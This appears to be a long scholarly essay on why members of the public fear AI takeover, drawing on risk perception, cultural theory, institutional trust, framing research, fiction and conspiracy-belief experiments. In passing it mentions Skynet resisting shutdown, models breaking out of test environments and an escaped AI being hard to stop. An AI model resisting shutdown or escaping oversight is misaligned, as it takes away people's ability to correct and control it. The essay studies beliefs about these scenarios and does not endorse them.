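Most of these figures compare hazards, and critics, notably the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, have pointed out that such comparisons explain little about how people differ. If nearly everyone finds nuclear power more dreadful and riskier than bicycles, average dread and average perceived risk will correlate strongly, but that won't explain why one person fears a nearby reactor and a neighbor doesn't. Hussain and colleagues' nine qualities account for 82% of the variation in average perceived risk between hazards. When Sjöberg looked at individuals' answers, the share explained was only about a fifth.

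According to this account of AI fear, people who feel less control will see more danger, so testing it requires evidence that compares individuals. Carbone and colleagues provide a little of this evidence. Within each of the seven hazards they studied, including generative AI, people who gave higher dread ratings also tended to see more risk. But controllability was only one of five questions in the dread score. Another asked whether the risk is common or terrifying, which is close to asking about the size of the risk again.

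Their correlations between perceived risk and unfamiliarity were mostly weak, and other studies differ on the direction. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, cite German studies in which people who knew more about AI saw less risk. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk. Either result is plausible, since learning about a technology can ease an unfounded fear or reveal a real problem.

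AI experts seem to divide over control. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and found two clusters, one that regarded AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The clusters also differed on how important AI safety is. The experts in the 1970s could use annual deaths to judge risk, but nobody has such figures for an AI takeover. For AI experts, though, controllability is a judgment about how the systems work, so it probably affects how dangerous they think AI is.

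### Which dangers a group chooses

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that the psychologists had overlooked the role of society. Their *Risk and Culture* (1982) argues that no community can worry about everything, so each picks the dangers that help it defend its way of life. One example is the Lele of Zaire, who suffered from fevers, tuberculosis, leprosy and pneumonia but worried mainly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis. They blamed these on wrongdoing, usually by a powerful leader or village elder. These dangers were real, but worrying about them also gave people a way to accuse the powerful.

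The theory, usually called the cultural theory of risk, predicts that people with egalitarian views, who distrust large organizations, will readily believe in an AI takeover because it puts the blame on rich companies. People who value free markets should suspect that the warnings are an excuse for regulation. Those who respect rank and expertise should stay calm as long as the recognized authorities do, but some of the most eminent scientists in the field are warning of the danger, so it's unclear what the theory predicts for this group.

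American politics fits Douglas and Wildavsky's theory only loosely. In YouGov's 2023 poll, fear of AI ending humanity was common on both left and right. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, conservatives were somewhat more likely than liberals to support banning advanced AI, and no less likely to support slowing it down. Left and right only roughly match the worldviews they described, but one would still expect a clearer divide.

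Worry about AI differs more between countries than between political parties. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues cite a survey in which 47% of North Americans were worried about harmful AI, compared with 25% of Southeast Asians and 11% of East Asians. They also cite research that found Chinese participants cared less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about connecting with it. Their own explanation of people's fears is based on human traits rather than control. In their survey of 10,000 people in 20 countries, people feared AI in a job such as judge or doctor when they thought it lacked the human traits the job requires.

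Critics of cultural theory usually argue that worldviews explain very little. Sjöberg estimated that they account for about 5 to 10% of the differences between people in perceived risk. A 1998 study of about 130 residents of Norwich, England, by Claire Marris and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, and found that qualities of the hazard, such as dread, explained far more. But Marris and colleagues also partially defended the theory. They argued that worldviews should be expected to have a weaker link to perceived risk, because a question about dread refers directly to the hazard, while a question about equality or authority is much less directly related to it. The links they found were weak, but each worldview was associated with concern about different risks, roughly as the theory predicts.

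This seems true of AI too. Someone's worldview may influence whether they blame the machines, the companies or the regulators, even if it doesn't predict well how frightened they are.

### Whether people trust those in charge

The British sociologist Brian Wynne put more weight on people's experience with particular institutions. He studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwestern England, after rain carried fallout from Chernobyl onto their hills in 1986. Officials first said there would be no problem, then banned the sale of sheep for three weeks, and then extended the ban indefinitely. Their scientists had relied on knowledge of clay soils, but in the acid peat of the hills, the grass could keep absorbing radioactive caesium. They also gave advice that made little sense to farmers who kept sheep on open hills.

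The farmers judged the scientists as well as the radiation. Many suspected that some of the contamination had come from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where the authorities had been secretive about a reactor fire in 1957. Wynne argues that this was reasonable. People who can't measure a hazard themselves have to ask whether the people in charge are competent and honest.

Wynne's view suggests that people who distrust AI companies and regulators will see more danger in AI, and that their fear will grow when an institution is caught in a mistake or a lie. He would also expect better explanations of the technology to do little to reassure people who have learned to distrust the source. Unlike the psychometric studies, his approach can explain why the same technology seems safe under one owner and dangerous under another.

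American research on who worries about technology found a similar pattern. In 1994 James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a survey of about 1,500 adults who had rated 25 environmental and health hazards. White men rated every hazard lower, on average, than white women, nonwhite men or nonwhite women did. The difference came mainly from about 30% of the white men, who considered the risks extremely low. This group had more education and higher incomes than the rest, was more conservative, and trusted institutions and authorities more.

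Melissa Finucane and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2000 with more Black, Hispanic and Asian participants, and white men again stood out. Both teams suspected that power was part of the reason. People who help run a technology or profit from it may see less danger in it than people who have little say. In 2007 the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues added a cultural explanation. The calmest white men in their study favored both hierarchy and individual freedom, and Kahan's team argued that these men were defending activities their social standing depended on.

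The pattern may not hold for AI. Palm and colleagues' review of earlier surveys finds that women are generally more worried than men, but it finds no consistent differences by race, education or income. In Pew's healthcare survey, White adults were the most likely to report having little say. If that were enough to cause alarm, they should also be more worried, but Pew's figures on control don't show whether they are.

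The evidence on trust is better. Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk by averaging people's agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations. Perceived risk had a correlation of −0.39 with trust in AI companies and −0.43 with trust in AI systems themselves. People with more trust tended to see less risk, but trust in AI companies accounts for only about 15% of the differences in perceived risk.

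Part of this link comes from the questions themselves. One of the three questions about companies was whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. People who think the creators can do this have little reason to fear a takeover, even if they doubt the companies' honesty. This makes the result a weaker test of Wynne's view but more relevant to AI takeover, since it suggests that some people see danger in AI because they doubt its makers can control it.

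The results for government are weaker. A single question about trust in governments had a correlation of −0.31 with perceived risk. When Bullock and colleagues combined it with two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, the correlation shrank to −0.12. Apparently a government's power to act does little to reassure people who don't trust it to use that power. People who trusted government were more likely to support slowing or banning AI, other things being equal, while people who trusted companies were less likely to support slowing it.

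Trust in the software may affect how risky it seems in everyday use. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a study of AI that helps people make decisions, people who found the system more humanlike trusted its abilities more, and those who trusted its abilities more saw less risk. But finding the system humanlike also had a small direct link with seeing more risk, which partly offset the link through trust.

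These surveys don't show whether distrust makes people see danger or seeing danger makes them distrustful. Both may also come from a general dislike of AI. In a 2005 study of genetically modified food in Britain, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon concluded that people's trust in the regulators was more a result than a cause of whether they found the food acceptable. A general tendency to worry could also contribute. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which uses Pew data to sort Americans by their attitudes to AI, notes that people who find one kind of technology threatening tend to fear others as well. To find out whether losing control makes AI seem more dangerous, researchers would have to change how much control people have, or feel they have, and then ask them how dangerous AI seems.

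## Why a story about AI takeover fits what people already feel

Feeling powerless may make AI seem more dangerous, but it doesn't explain why people would believe a story about machines taking over. They could just as easily believe that AI will make a few companies very rich and everyone else poor. Sociologists who study protest movements have a theory about why audiences accept one account of their troubles and ignore another.

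### What makes a message resonate

A social movement has to tell people what is wrong, who is to blame, what to do about it and why they should help. Sociologists call this account a frame. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000), Robert Benford and David Snow list six qualities that help a frame resonate with its audience.

Three qualities make a frame believable. The first is consistency, which means that a movement's claims agree with one another and with its behavior. The second is empirical credibility, which means that the audience can point to events that look like evidence, even if the evidence is bad. Members of the Heaven's Gate cult, who killed themselves believing they would board a spacecraft, could point to a real comet that they thought it was following. The third is the standing of the speaker. In the 1980s, peace groups invited former members of the defense establishment,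 such as Daniel Ellsberg, to speak at their rallies.

The other three concern the frame's relevance to people's lives. Centrality means that the frame appeals to something people care deeply about. Experiential commensurability means that it matches their everyday experience. Experience can also turn people against a message. Many Czech women rejected feminism in the 1990s because an unpopular communist state had already imposed its own version of equality on them, which meant a job on top of the housework. Narrative fidelity means that the frame fits the stories a culture already tells. Benford and Snow cite many studies that support this last quality, but very little research on consistency.

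The obvious objection is that the theory is circular. Giorgi (2017), in *The Mind and Heart of Resonance*, complains that most researchers wait until a message has succeeded and then infer that it resonated. She mentions food experts who attribute the success of sushi in America to the California roll, which put familiar ingredients such as avocado and cucumber into an unfamiliar dish. That explanation is plausible, but if the roll had failed, the same experts could have said that the seaweed was too unfamiliar. An explanation of why Jacob Coxon's warning succeeded in 2026 can easily be circular in the same way.

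A message may also win for reasons unrelated to its audience. Benford and Snow describe a study of the American civil rights movement that found the language of rights prevailed over rival frames because of who controlled the funding, who had allies among politicians and whom those politicians repressed.

To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need to measure the fit separately from the success. Ketelaars (2016), in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord*, did this for 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and Britain. She and her colleagues split the organizers' leaflets into 583 claims. They then asked demonstrators, in open questions, why they had come, who or what was to blame and what should happen next, and 5,495 people answered all three. The more people repeated a claim in their own words, the more resonant the researchers considered it.

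After adjusting for other differences, such as how prominent a claim was in the leaflet, she found that about 13% of demonstrators mentioned a typical claim about daily life, compared with 7% for more distant or technical claims. Whom the organizers blamed made a bigger difference. About 35% of demonstrators repeated the blame when organizers blamed a particular person or organization, compared with 22% for a general group such as banks and 13% for an abstract force such as the economic system.

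All 29 demonstrations drew a crowd, so their success can't explain why people remembered some claims and not others. However, everyone in the study had already decided to protest, and only about 30% of those who received a questionnaire returned it. The study shows which parts of a message its supporters remember, and these may not be the parts that would persuade a doubter.

### Testing the 2023 letter on one reader

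The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), for example, calls for a six-month pause. It describes an "out-of-control race" between laboratories and asks whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". A tenant might read it a week after a computer rejected her claim for housing benefit and nobody at the office could explain or change the decision.

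| Quality | Words or feature of the letter | Likely fit for the tenant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" | Mixed, since Elon Musk and the head of Stability AI both signed |
| Empirical credibility | "not even their creators" can understand or reliably control AI | Good, since nobody could explain her own case |
| Standing of the speaker | Signatures from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Steve Wozniak | Good if she respects scientists and engineers |
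| Centrality | "risk loss of control of our civilization" | Good for "control", doubtful for "civilization" |
| Everyday experience | "automate away all the jobs" | Good if her own job seems at risk |
| Familiar stories | Minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" | Very good for anyone who has seen a robot film |

These are guesses about an imaginary reader, but Ketelaars's results allow a more definite prediction. If the tenant resembles the demonstrators, she will remember the jobs and the tech bosses and forget about civilization. The phrase about civilization is far from her daily life and gives her nobody to blame, while "unelected tech leaders" at least gives her a group of people.

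The signatories may have made up for this by the order of their questions. They ask first about propaganda, then jobs, then nonhuman minds that might replace us, and finally losing control of civilization. A reader who has seen fake news and worries about her job has agreed twice before reaching anything she hasn't experienced. Whether this order persuades real readers is unknown. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May 2023, but it would be circular to treat them as proof that the letter resonated and then use that resonance to explain why people signed.

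The tenant's experience could also count against the letter. The software that turned her down probably seemed stupid, and people who mostly deal with software like that have reason to resent it but little reason to expect machines to soon outsmart everyone and take over. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed a salesman of customer service software who had tested an ambitious "God bot" built by a bank's IT department. When he typed that his laptop was broken, the bot replied that it didn't understand and gave him a phone number.

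In his research on the campaign against nuclear weapons, Benford found that the more activists stressed how severe and urgent the threat was, the less they felt able to do anything about it. They kept going by appealing to duty. If warnings about AI have the same effect, some of the powerlessness that believers report in polls is a result of the story, not a reason they believe it.

### From the golem to Skynet

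Takeover stories descend from much older ones. In Jewish folklore, a golem is an artificial being brought to life to obey its creator. According to the Taipei Times (2023), most golems in the folk tales served people well, but secular versions told in early nineteenth-century Prague included a disobedient and destructive one. The newspaper says this version probably influenced Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). Shelley's creature is highly intelligent and learns to speak and to read poetry, and he turns on his maker only after people treat him as a monster. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov later mocked the fear that such creatures will replace or destroy us as the "Frankenstein complex".

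Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", replaced the lone creature with mass-produced artificial workers. A factory sells them to the whole world until they revolt and kill everyone but one man. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its first sequel, a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war after its operators try to switch it off. This is already quite close to the modern scenario in which an AI system resists shutdown. TechRadar notes that people joke about Skynet, or about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whenever a company holds back a model as too powerful or a model breaks out of its test environment.

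Such stories were well known in Britain before chatbots were. Cave and Coughlan presented their respondents with four hopes about AI, each paired with a fear. AI might make life easier or make people obsolete. It might extend people's lives or take away their humanity, and satisfy their desires or alienate them from one another. It might also give people power over their enemies or rise up against humans. Stories about automation were the best known, followed by those about AI becoming more powerful than people. Only two of the eight, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern. When asked what AI was, 42% gave a plausible definition, and 25% thought it meant robots.

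In 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT, 36% of the British public believed that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). Few of them can have knowingly had much experience of AI. Films could have caused their fear, but some of them may instead have been following Stephen Hawking, who gave a widely reported warning to the same effect in 2014.

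*Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) describes a Royal Society survey that offers better evidence for the influence of fiction. People in Britain were more afraid of AI in household devices and driverless cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. They worried more about machines with bodies, which are what films show. If fear of AI came mainly from powerlessness in front of institutions, predictive policing should rank near the top, because a citizen can neither see how it works nor opt out. However, a car can also run someone over, which is a good reason to fear it more.

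Asia Times attributes much of the West's fear of runaway AI to 1980s science fiction, and contrasts that fear with attitudes elsewhere. This might help explain why North Americans worry so much more than East Asians, but exposure alone can't be the explanation, because the *Terminator* films have drawn large audiences in Japan and China too. Religion might also contribute. An essay from the Social Science Research Council places AI doom in a much older tradition of apocalyptic prediction, and cites a list of more than 200 public forecasts of the end of the world, most of them from the Abrahamic religions.

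Fiction is hard to blame for this unease, mainly because it also shows technology serving people. Golems served people as well as attacking them, and the computer in *Star Trek* does what the crew ask. One person interviewed by Anthis and colleagues contrasted Captain Kirk, "the master of technology", with the passengers in *WALL-E*, who are slaves to it. He evidently knew both stories and had to decide which was closer to real life. The trends in news coverage are also hard to explain as a simple effect of fiction. On this evidence, fiction is more likely to give an existing unease a plot and a villain than to create it. But nobody seems to have compared otherwise similar people who did and didn't grow up with these stories.

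The plot still matters. *From Monsters to Mazes* examines *Frankenstein* as the source of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of the future a technology will bring, and compares it with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. In Kafka's novel, the police arrest a bank official named Josef K. without telling him the charge. He spends a year going from office to office, and nobody he meets can settle his case or even explain it.

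Like Josef K., our tenant faces a maze of offices, and nothing in it resembles a creature that hates its maker. So the takeover story fits familiar stories much more easily than it fits everyday experience, and it needs something to connect the offices to the creature.

### Companies and states as artificial agents

Several writers argue that people already live under the power of artificial agents, namely companies and states. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang objected that companies already behave this way, pursuing growth without considering whether it is worth the damage. He suspected that technology executives imagine a ruthless AI because the companies they know are ruthless.

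That same month, the novelist Charles Stross told a hackers' conference in Leipzig that corporations are a slow kind of AI. They are artificial, they have their own goals, and the law treats them as persons. They also outlast their employees, who are replaced like cells in a body.

David Runciman, a political theorist at Cambridge, extended this argument to the state in *The Handover* (2023). He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man. He argues that people handed many of their decisions to states and companies over the last few centuries, and became safer and richer as a result. These bodies can do things no individual can. A state, for instance, still owes money after everyone who borrowed it has died.

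The comparison makes a takeover easier to imagine, because the tenant has already dealt with a faceless benefits office that pursues its own targets and doesn't listen to her. She only has to picture the same office with fewer people and better software. She doesn't need to believe that machines will become conscious or evil, since the office is neither. Winner similarly argues that people keep serving large technical systems because they depend on them. The idea also appears in *R.U.R.*, where one of the factory's managers explains, as the robots surround it, that the company kept making them because the whole world wanted to buy them.

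As an argument about AI, though, the comparison has serious weaknesses. A company consists of people who can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, as Coxon did, and it can't survive without workers and customers. In the worst takeover scenarios, the AI system needs neither. It could also copy itself in minutes, whereas a company may take years to double its staff. These differences suggest an AI system that escaped control would be harder to stop than any company, so someone who relies on the comparison may underestimate the danger.

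Comparing AI to a company can also exaggerate the danger. When the public can't control a company, its directors and owners usually can, and a court can dissolve it. Power has then moved from many people to a few, which is very different from nobody having any. People have lived with large companies for more than four centuries. Some did terrible harm, including the East India Company, which conquered much of India, but humanity survived them. And although a company pursues goals its staff never chose, we have to study a computer program to learn whether it will do the same.

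The comparison doesn't necessarily lead people to fear a takeover, either. Chiang used it to argue that we should worry about capitalism instead. Deepak, a data scientist whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed in 2023, also described a danger that comes from people. He compared the AI companies with the British traders who ruined India's textile industry by buying cheap cotton there, processing it in Britain and selling it back. He thought a few companies or countries could now manipulate people as well as economies.

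### Whether people join the two themselves

If the takeover story extends an everyday feeling, people should sometimes connect the two without help from novelists. Reddit is one place to look. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) draws on 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction, and uses language models to give each post a single main theme.

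The published breakdown covers 1,185 posts, fewer than half of those collected. In it, 12.3% are mainly about misaligned AI and existential risk, while 38.6% are about addiction, relapse, coping and mental health. The users in this larger group had lost control of their own behavior. One had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot. The posts about addiction contained the most sadness and disgust, while fear was stronger in the group that included existential risk.

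These percentages don't describe the public, since they depend on which forums the researchers chose. They also don't measure how often people connect the two subjects. Zhu and colleagues, not the users, grouped existential risk and privacy under the heading "Autonomy and Sense of Control". Each post has only one main theme, so a post about both a useless helpline and human extinction would count under only one of them.

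Their examples are more helpful. One user had tried repeatedly to "reach a human" in an automated system, and feared a future at the "mercy of apathetic AI agents". Another thought that if an AI system's instinct was to "catalog my weaknesses", more powerful ones might "use people instead of helping them". Both users imagined their own experience on a larger scale, as we would expect from the account, but neither imagined extinction.

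Some of the users who did fear extinction or loss of control seem to have learned the fear from others. One was "genuinely terrified" after following what experts said about AI risk. Another cited Harari's story about GPT-4 and the puzzle. These posts fit the explanations based on expert testimony and reported incidents better than the one based on powerlessness. But the researchers picked them as illustrations, so we can't treat them as a sample.

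The study by Anthis and colleagues is larger but further from ordinary users. It combined 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with about 371,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. A computer model grouped the words in these texts into topics based on how people use them. In the Twitter posts, the words closest to the topic the researchers labeled "Existential Risk" were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", which are more typical of films and philosophy than of offices. Customer service was a separate topic in the newspapers, with words such as "live chat" and "booking".

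Finding separate topics doesn't prove that people keep the subjects apart, because one person can easily combine them. Anthis and colleagues describe the topics as building blocks for doing so. The Twitter data also end in April 2023, before most people had much experience with AI systems that act on their own. Still, neither study found that people commonly move from everyday frustrations to thinking about the end of humanity, and the account would be much stronger if one had.

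The story didn't resonate at all with one interviewee, Sergio, who regarded AI as a tool. He said of words like "catastrophic": "I switch off completely". Anthis and colleagues point out that people simplify what they hear, so those warned that superintelligence is coming and needs strict regulation may take away only that it is coming. That prospect may excite investors and entrepreneurs. Sam Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent years trying to slow AI down, with an important part in the decision to start OpenAI.

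## Does feeling powerless make people believe in AI catastrophe?

Suppose two people read the same article about an AI takeover. One feels that she has some say over the technology in her life, and the other feels that he has none. If the feeling of powerlessness makes people receptive to such stories, the article should change his mind more than hers. We can write this prediction as an equation:

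belief = a + b1(story heard) + b2(felt loss of control) + b3(story heard × felt loss of control)

Belief could be the probability, from 0 to 100, that someone gives to an AI takeover. "Story heard" is 1 for people who have read the article and 0 for the rest. "Felt loss of control" is 1 for people who feel powerless and 0 for people who don't. Then a is the starting belief of someone who feels in control, and b1 is how far the story moves that person. b2 is how much more the powerless believe before they hear the story, and b3 is how much further the story moves them than it moves everyone else. Here is an example with invented numbers:

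| | Has not heard the story | Has heard it | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feels in control | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Feels powerless | 35 | 55 | +20 |

In this example, a is 20, b1 is 10, b2 is 15 and b3 is 10. If b3 were zero, the 55 would be 45. People who feel powerless would still be more worried, but the story would have raised worry equally in both groups, so feeling powerless would not have made people more receptive to it.

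The account is therefore correct only if b3 is above zero. In its strong version, b1 is also close to zero, because the story hardly affects people who feel in control. If people simply respond to arguments, b1 should be positive and b3 about zero.

Even a good experiment could miss a real effect of powerlessness on how much these stories persuade people. Powerless people may have already heard so many warnings that they answer near the top of the scale, so one more article can't raise their answers much. Researchers would need participants who haven't made up their minds, and such people must be harder to find now than in 2023.

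### What a correlation leaves open

Most studies measure people's feelings and beliefs at the same moment, so they are at best evidence about b2. The largest correlation comes from the first of four studies in *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025), in which 300 Americans said whether they agreed with ten conspiracy theories about AI. Half of the theories were about governments and companies using AI against people, and half were about AI itself acting against people, for example by collecting information "in order to monitor and control humanity". People believed more of the theories the more they felt that AI had made their lives uncontrollable (a correlation of 0.54) or had made them powerless (0.53).

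These correlations are high for this kind of research, partly because of how the questions were worded. One question was "because of AI, do you feel powerless?", and a person has to blame AI for something before answering yes. Few people answered yes, and the average answer was about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Stories of AI catastrophe could also make people feel powerless, and something similar seems to have happened among Benford's peace activists. In the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, just reading about AI in government increased people's sense of lost control. A survey taken afterward would find the same correlation between feeling powerless and believing the story, whichever came first.

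A third factor might cause both the feeling of powerlessness and the belief in AI catastrophe. In June 2023 the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans, some of whom had just spent ten minutes or more with a chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reports that people viewed AI's impact less favorably if they were lonelier or higher in neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions, and more favorably if they had more self-esteem and social confidence. An anxious person may well feel less in control of life and also expect worse things from AI, without one causing the other.

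Most of Guingrich and Graziano's participants disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world". That was a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and polls from 2026 show very different results. The link with temperament may have changed less, since personality changes slowly.

Findings about fear of AI can depend heavily on what else researchers take into account. In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) report a small survey of 159 Americans about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself. People who feared it more had less favorable attitudes to AI (a correlation of −0.30), but once the statistical model accounted for their other feelings about the singularity, greater fear went with more favorable attitudes. Fear and the other feelings overlap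 so much that the model probably can't separate them. Felt loss of control overlaps with general dislike of AI in much the same way.

### Looking for order elsewhere

The best-known explanation for why powerless people would be more receptive is compensatory control theory, which Aaron Kay and colleagues summarized in *Compensatory Control* (2009). They propose that people need to see the world as orderly rather than random, and that people who lose control over their own lives can satisfy that need in other ways. They may see patterns in noise, adopt superstitions, believe in conspiracies, defend the institutions that keep order, or believe in a God who intervenes. Kay and colleagues consider these options interchangeable.

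The most famous evidence comes from six experiments in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008). In one, 25 people recalled a threatening situation, either one they could control or one they couldn't. They then looked at ten pictures of random dots and read short accounts of events that might be connected, such as a rise in emails before a missed promotion. Those who had recalled lacking control saw an average of 2.9 images in the dots, compared with 0.9 for the others, and rated a conspiracy as more likely (4.4 against 3.5). Since both groups had recalled a threat, the difference seemed to come from the lack of control.

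In another experiment, the effect disappeared when people first thought about a value important to them. Whitson and Galinsky took this to mean that people see false patterns to relieve an unpleasant feeling, and stop when something else relieves it.

They admitted that their samples were small. Almost all the p-values for their main comparisons are between 0.02 and 0.05, just under the usual cutoff for significance. This is a little suspicious, because real effects tested on so few people would normally produce a wider range of p-values.

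Applied to AI, the theory doesn't clearly predict fear. A clerk who has lost her job to software might decide that the technology companies are plotting against people like her. She might equally put her faith in the government to regulate them, or come to trust the software itself because it seems more orderly than her old boss. In a thesis at the University of Waterloo, Justin Friesen found that people whose sense of control he had threatened liked hierarchy more, because it offers structure. If these responses are substitutes for one another, some powerless people should be less afraid of AI than average.

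AI takeover stories also seem unlikely to comfort people who feel powerless. In most of them, humans have completely lost control to an AI that doesn't care about them. In a conspiracy theory, somebody is at least in control, but *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2020) questions whether even this helps much, because the people in control are supposed to be evil and there are easier ways to feel secure.

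Psychologists have tested many times how losing control affects belief in conspiracy theories. Their research is worth looking at, but only as an analogy, because AI takeover stories aren't conspiracy theories. They don't need a secret plot, and well-known scientists argue for them in public.

### Other laboratories try to repeat the experiments

The experiments mostly failed to replicate. *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (van Elk and Lodder, 2018) reports seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, belief in the paranormal and the tendency to sense that someone is there, none of which showed an effect. Van Elk and Lodder also reanalyzed an earlier summary of the research and found strong signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

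In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2019), Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, including Kay, repeated Kay's original experiment on belief in a controlling God. The original had nine people in each group, while the new one had 829 Dutch and American participants. Those who recalled lacking control did not believe more strongly in such a God than those who recalled having it. Americans who generally felt less control over their lives did believe more strongly than other Americans, but there was no such difference among the Dutch.

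Stojanov and colleagues also found a correlation without evidence of a causal effect when they studied conspiracy beliefs. Among the 272 Americans in their first experiment, those who felt less in control of their lives believed more in conspiracies (a correlation of −0.24 between control and belief). But making people feel less in control didn't detectably increase their belief. Participants described either an event they couldn't control, one they could, or last night's dinner. Describing an uncontrollable event lowered people's sense of control from 2.96 to 2.64 on a four-point scale. Their belief in conspiracies averaged 3.66 out of 7, slightly below the 3.99 of the people who wrote about dinner, a difference that could be due to chance.

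They ran five more experiments. One left out the questions about control, in case answering them had restored participants' sense of control, and another asked about specific conspiracy theories instead of conspiracies in general. They found no effect in any of the six experiments.

*Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020), a meta-analysis of published and unpublished studies, found that the average effect of lacking control on conspiracy belief was a twentieth of a standard deviation (d = −0.05), which is indistinguishable from zero. The predicted effect appeared more often in studies that asked about specific theories than in studies of conspiracies in general. Feeling powerless might therefore still make people more likely to believe in an AI takeover, which is a fairly specific claim.

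Its defenders could also reasonably say that describing a bad memory for a few minutes is nothing like losing control in real life. Beliefs of this kind change little from month to month, so a writing exercise would have to be very powerful to shift them. *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories*, a survey that followed 498 Australians and New Zealanders for six months, found that about nine-tenths of the variation in these beliefs was between people rather than within the same person over time.

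Studies of real losses of control have found more evidence for an effect. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2022), in *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, studied people on the losing side of a referendum and victims of tornadoes. Belief in conspiracies rose among the losing voters, and belief in conspiracies about the weather rose among the tornado victims. Changes in people's sense of control predicted changes in their beliefs. But tornadoes also destroy homes and frighten people, and researchers can't randomly assign who experiences one, so the loss of control may not have been the cause.

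Anger is another possible explanation. *Free from conspiracies* looked at why people who see their society as less free believe more in conspiracies. They felt less in control, but their political anger predicted their beliefs and that feeling didn't. If AI is similar, Merchant's explanation of 2026 may be half right. People may have listened because they were angry at the companies, and such anger often accompanies powerlessness.

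Even the correlation is modest when researchers pool many studies. *Reasons to believe*, a meta-analysis of 279 studies and more than 137,000 people that Aleksandra Cichocka co-wrote, found a correlation of 0.16 between conspiracy beliefs and existential motives, which include the need to feel safe and in control. That corresponds to less than 3% of the differences between people in conspiracy beliefs.

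### Machines that need no instructions

The other three studies in *Suspicious of AI?* are experiments, and they did change what people believed. In the second, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, an imaginary AI system that recommends products in a shopping app. Zhao and colleagues varied whether the description said ShopWise needed instructions from users (low autonomy) or didn't (high autonomy), and whether it said ShopWise served the interests of users (high interdependence) or of the app's developers (low interdependence). Participants then rated five conspiracy theories, including one that governments or corporations use ShopWise to collect personal information and control society.

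The third study replaced the shopping app with a bank's chatbot, and the fourth repeated the shopping version with 400 Americans and 397 Chinese. The average belief, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows:

| Study | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Serves users | Serves the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping app, United States | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| Banking app, United States | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
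| Shopping app, United States and China | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

Every description that gave the machine more independence, or put it under someone else's control, made people more suspicious. This is better evidence than the recall experiments provide, since the effect appeared three times in samples of reasonable size. But every average was below 4, the midpoint of the scale. The descriptions made people less sure that the theories were false but did not convince most of them that the theories were true.

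Part of the effect also comes from the content of the descriptions. Zhao and colleagues note that their high-autonomy versions raised privacy issues. An app that gathers the information it needs for a company without asking is already monitoring its users to some extent, so people who read about one could easily conclude that companies use it for surveillance.

They proposed that people move from the description to the conspiracy theory because they start to see AI as a threat to society. The individual experiments gave mixed evidence for this. In the shopping study, perceived threat helped explain the effect of autonomy but not of interdependence, and in the banking study the reverse was true. When they pooled all the studies, perceived threat accounted for about 35% of one effect and 60% of the other, though the signs in the published figures look swapped, so it isn't clear which is which.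 A good part of the suspicion must have arisen in some other way.

In the first study, people who saw AI as more autonomous believed more of the conspiracy theories, and the researchers checked which feelings could account for this link. Threat to society accounted for more than three times as much of it as lack of control did (0.107 against 0.031), and powerlessness made no significant contribution. People seem to have been thinking more about what AI might do to everyone than about their own position.

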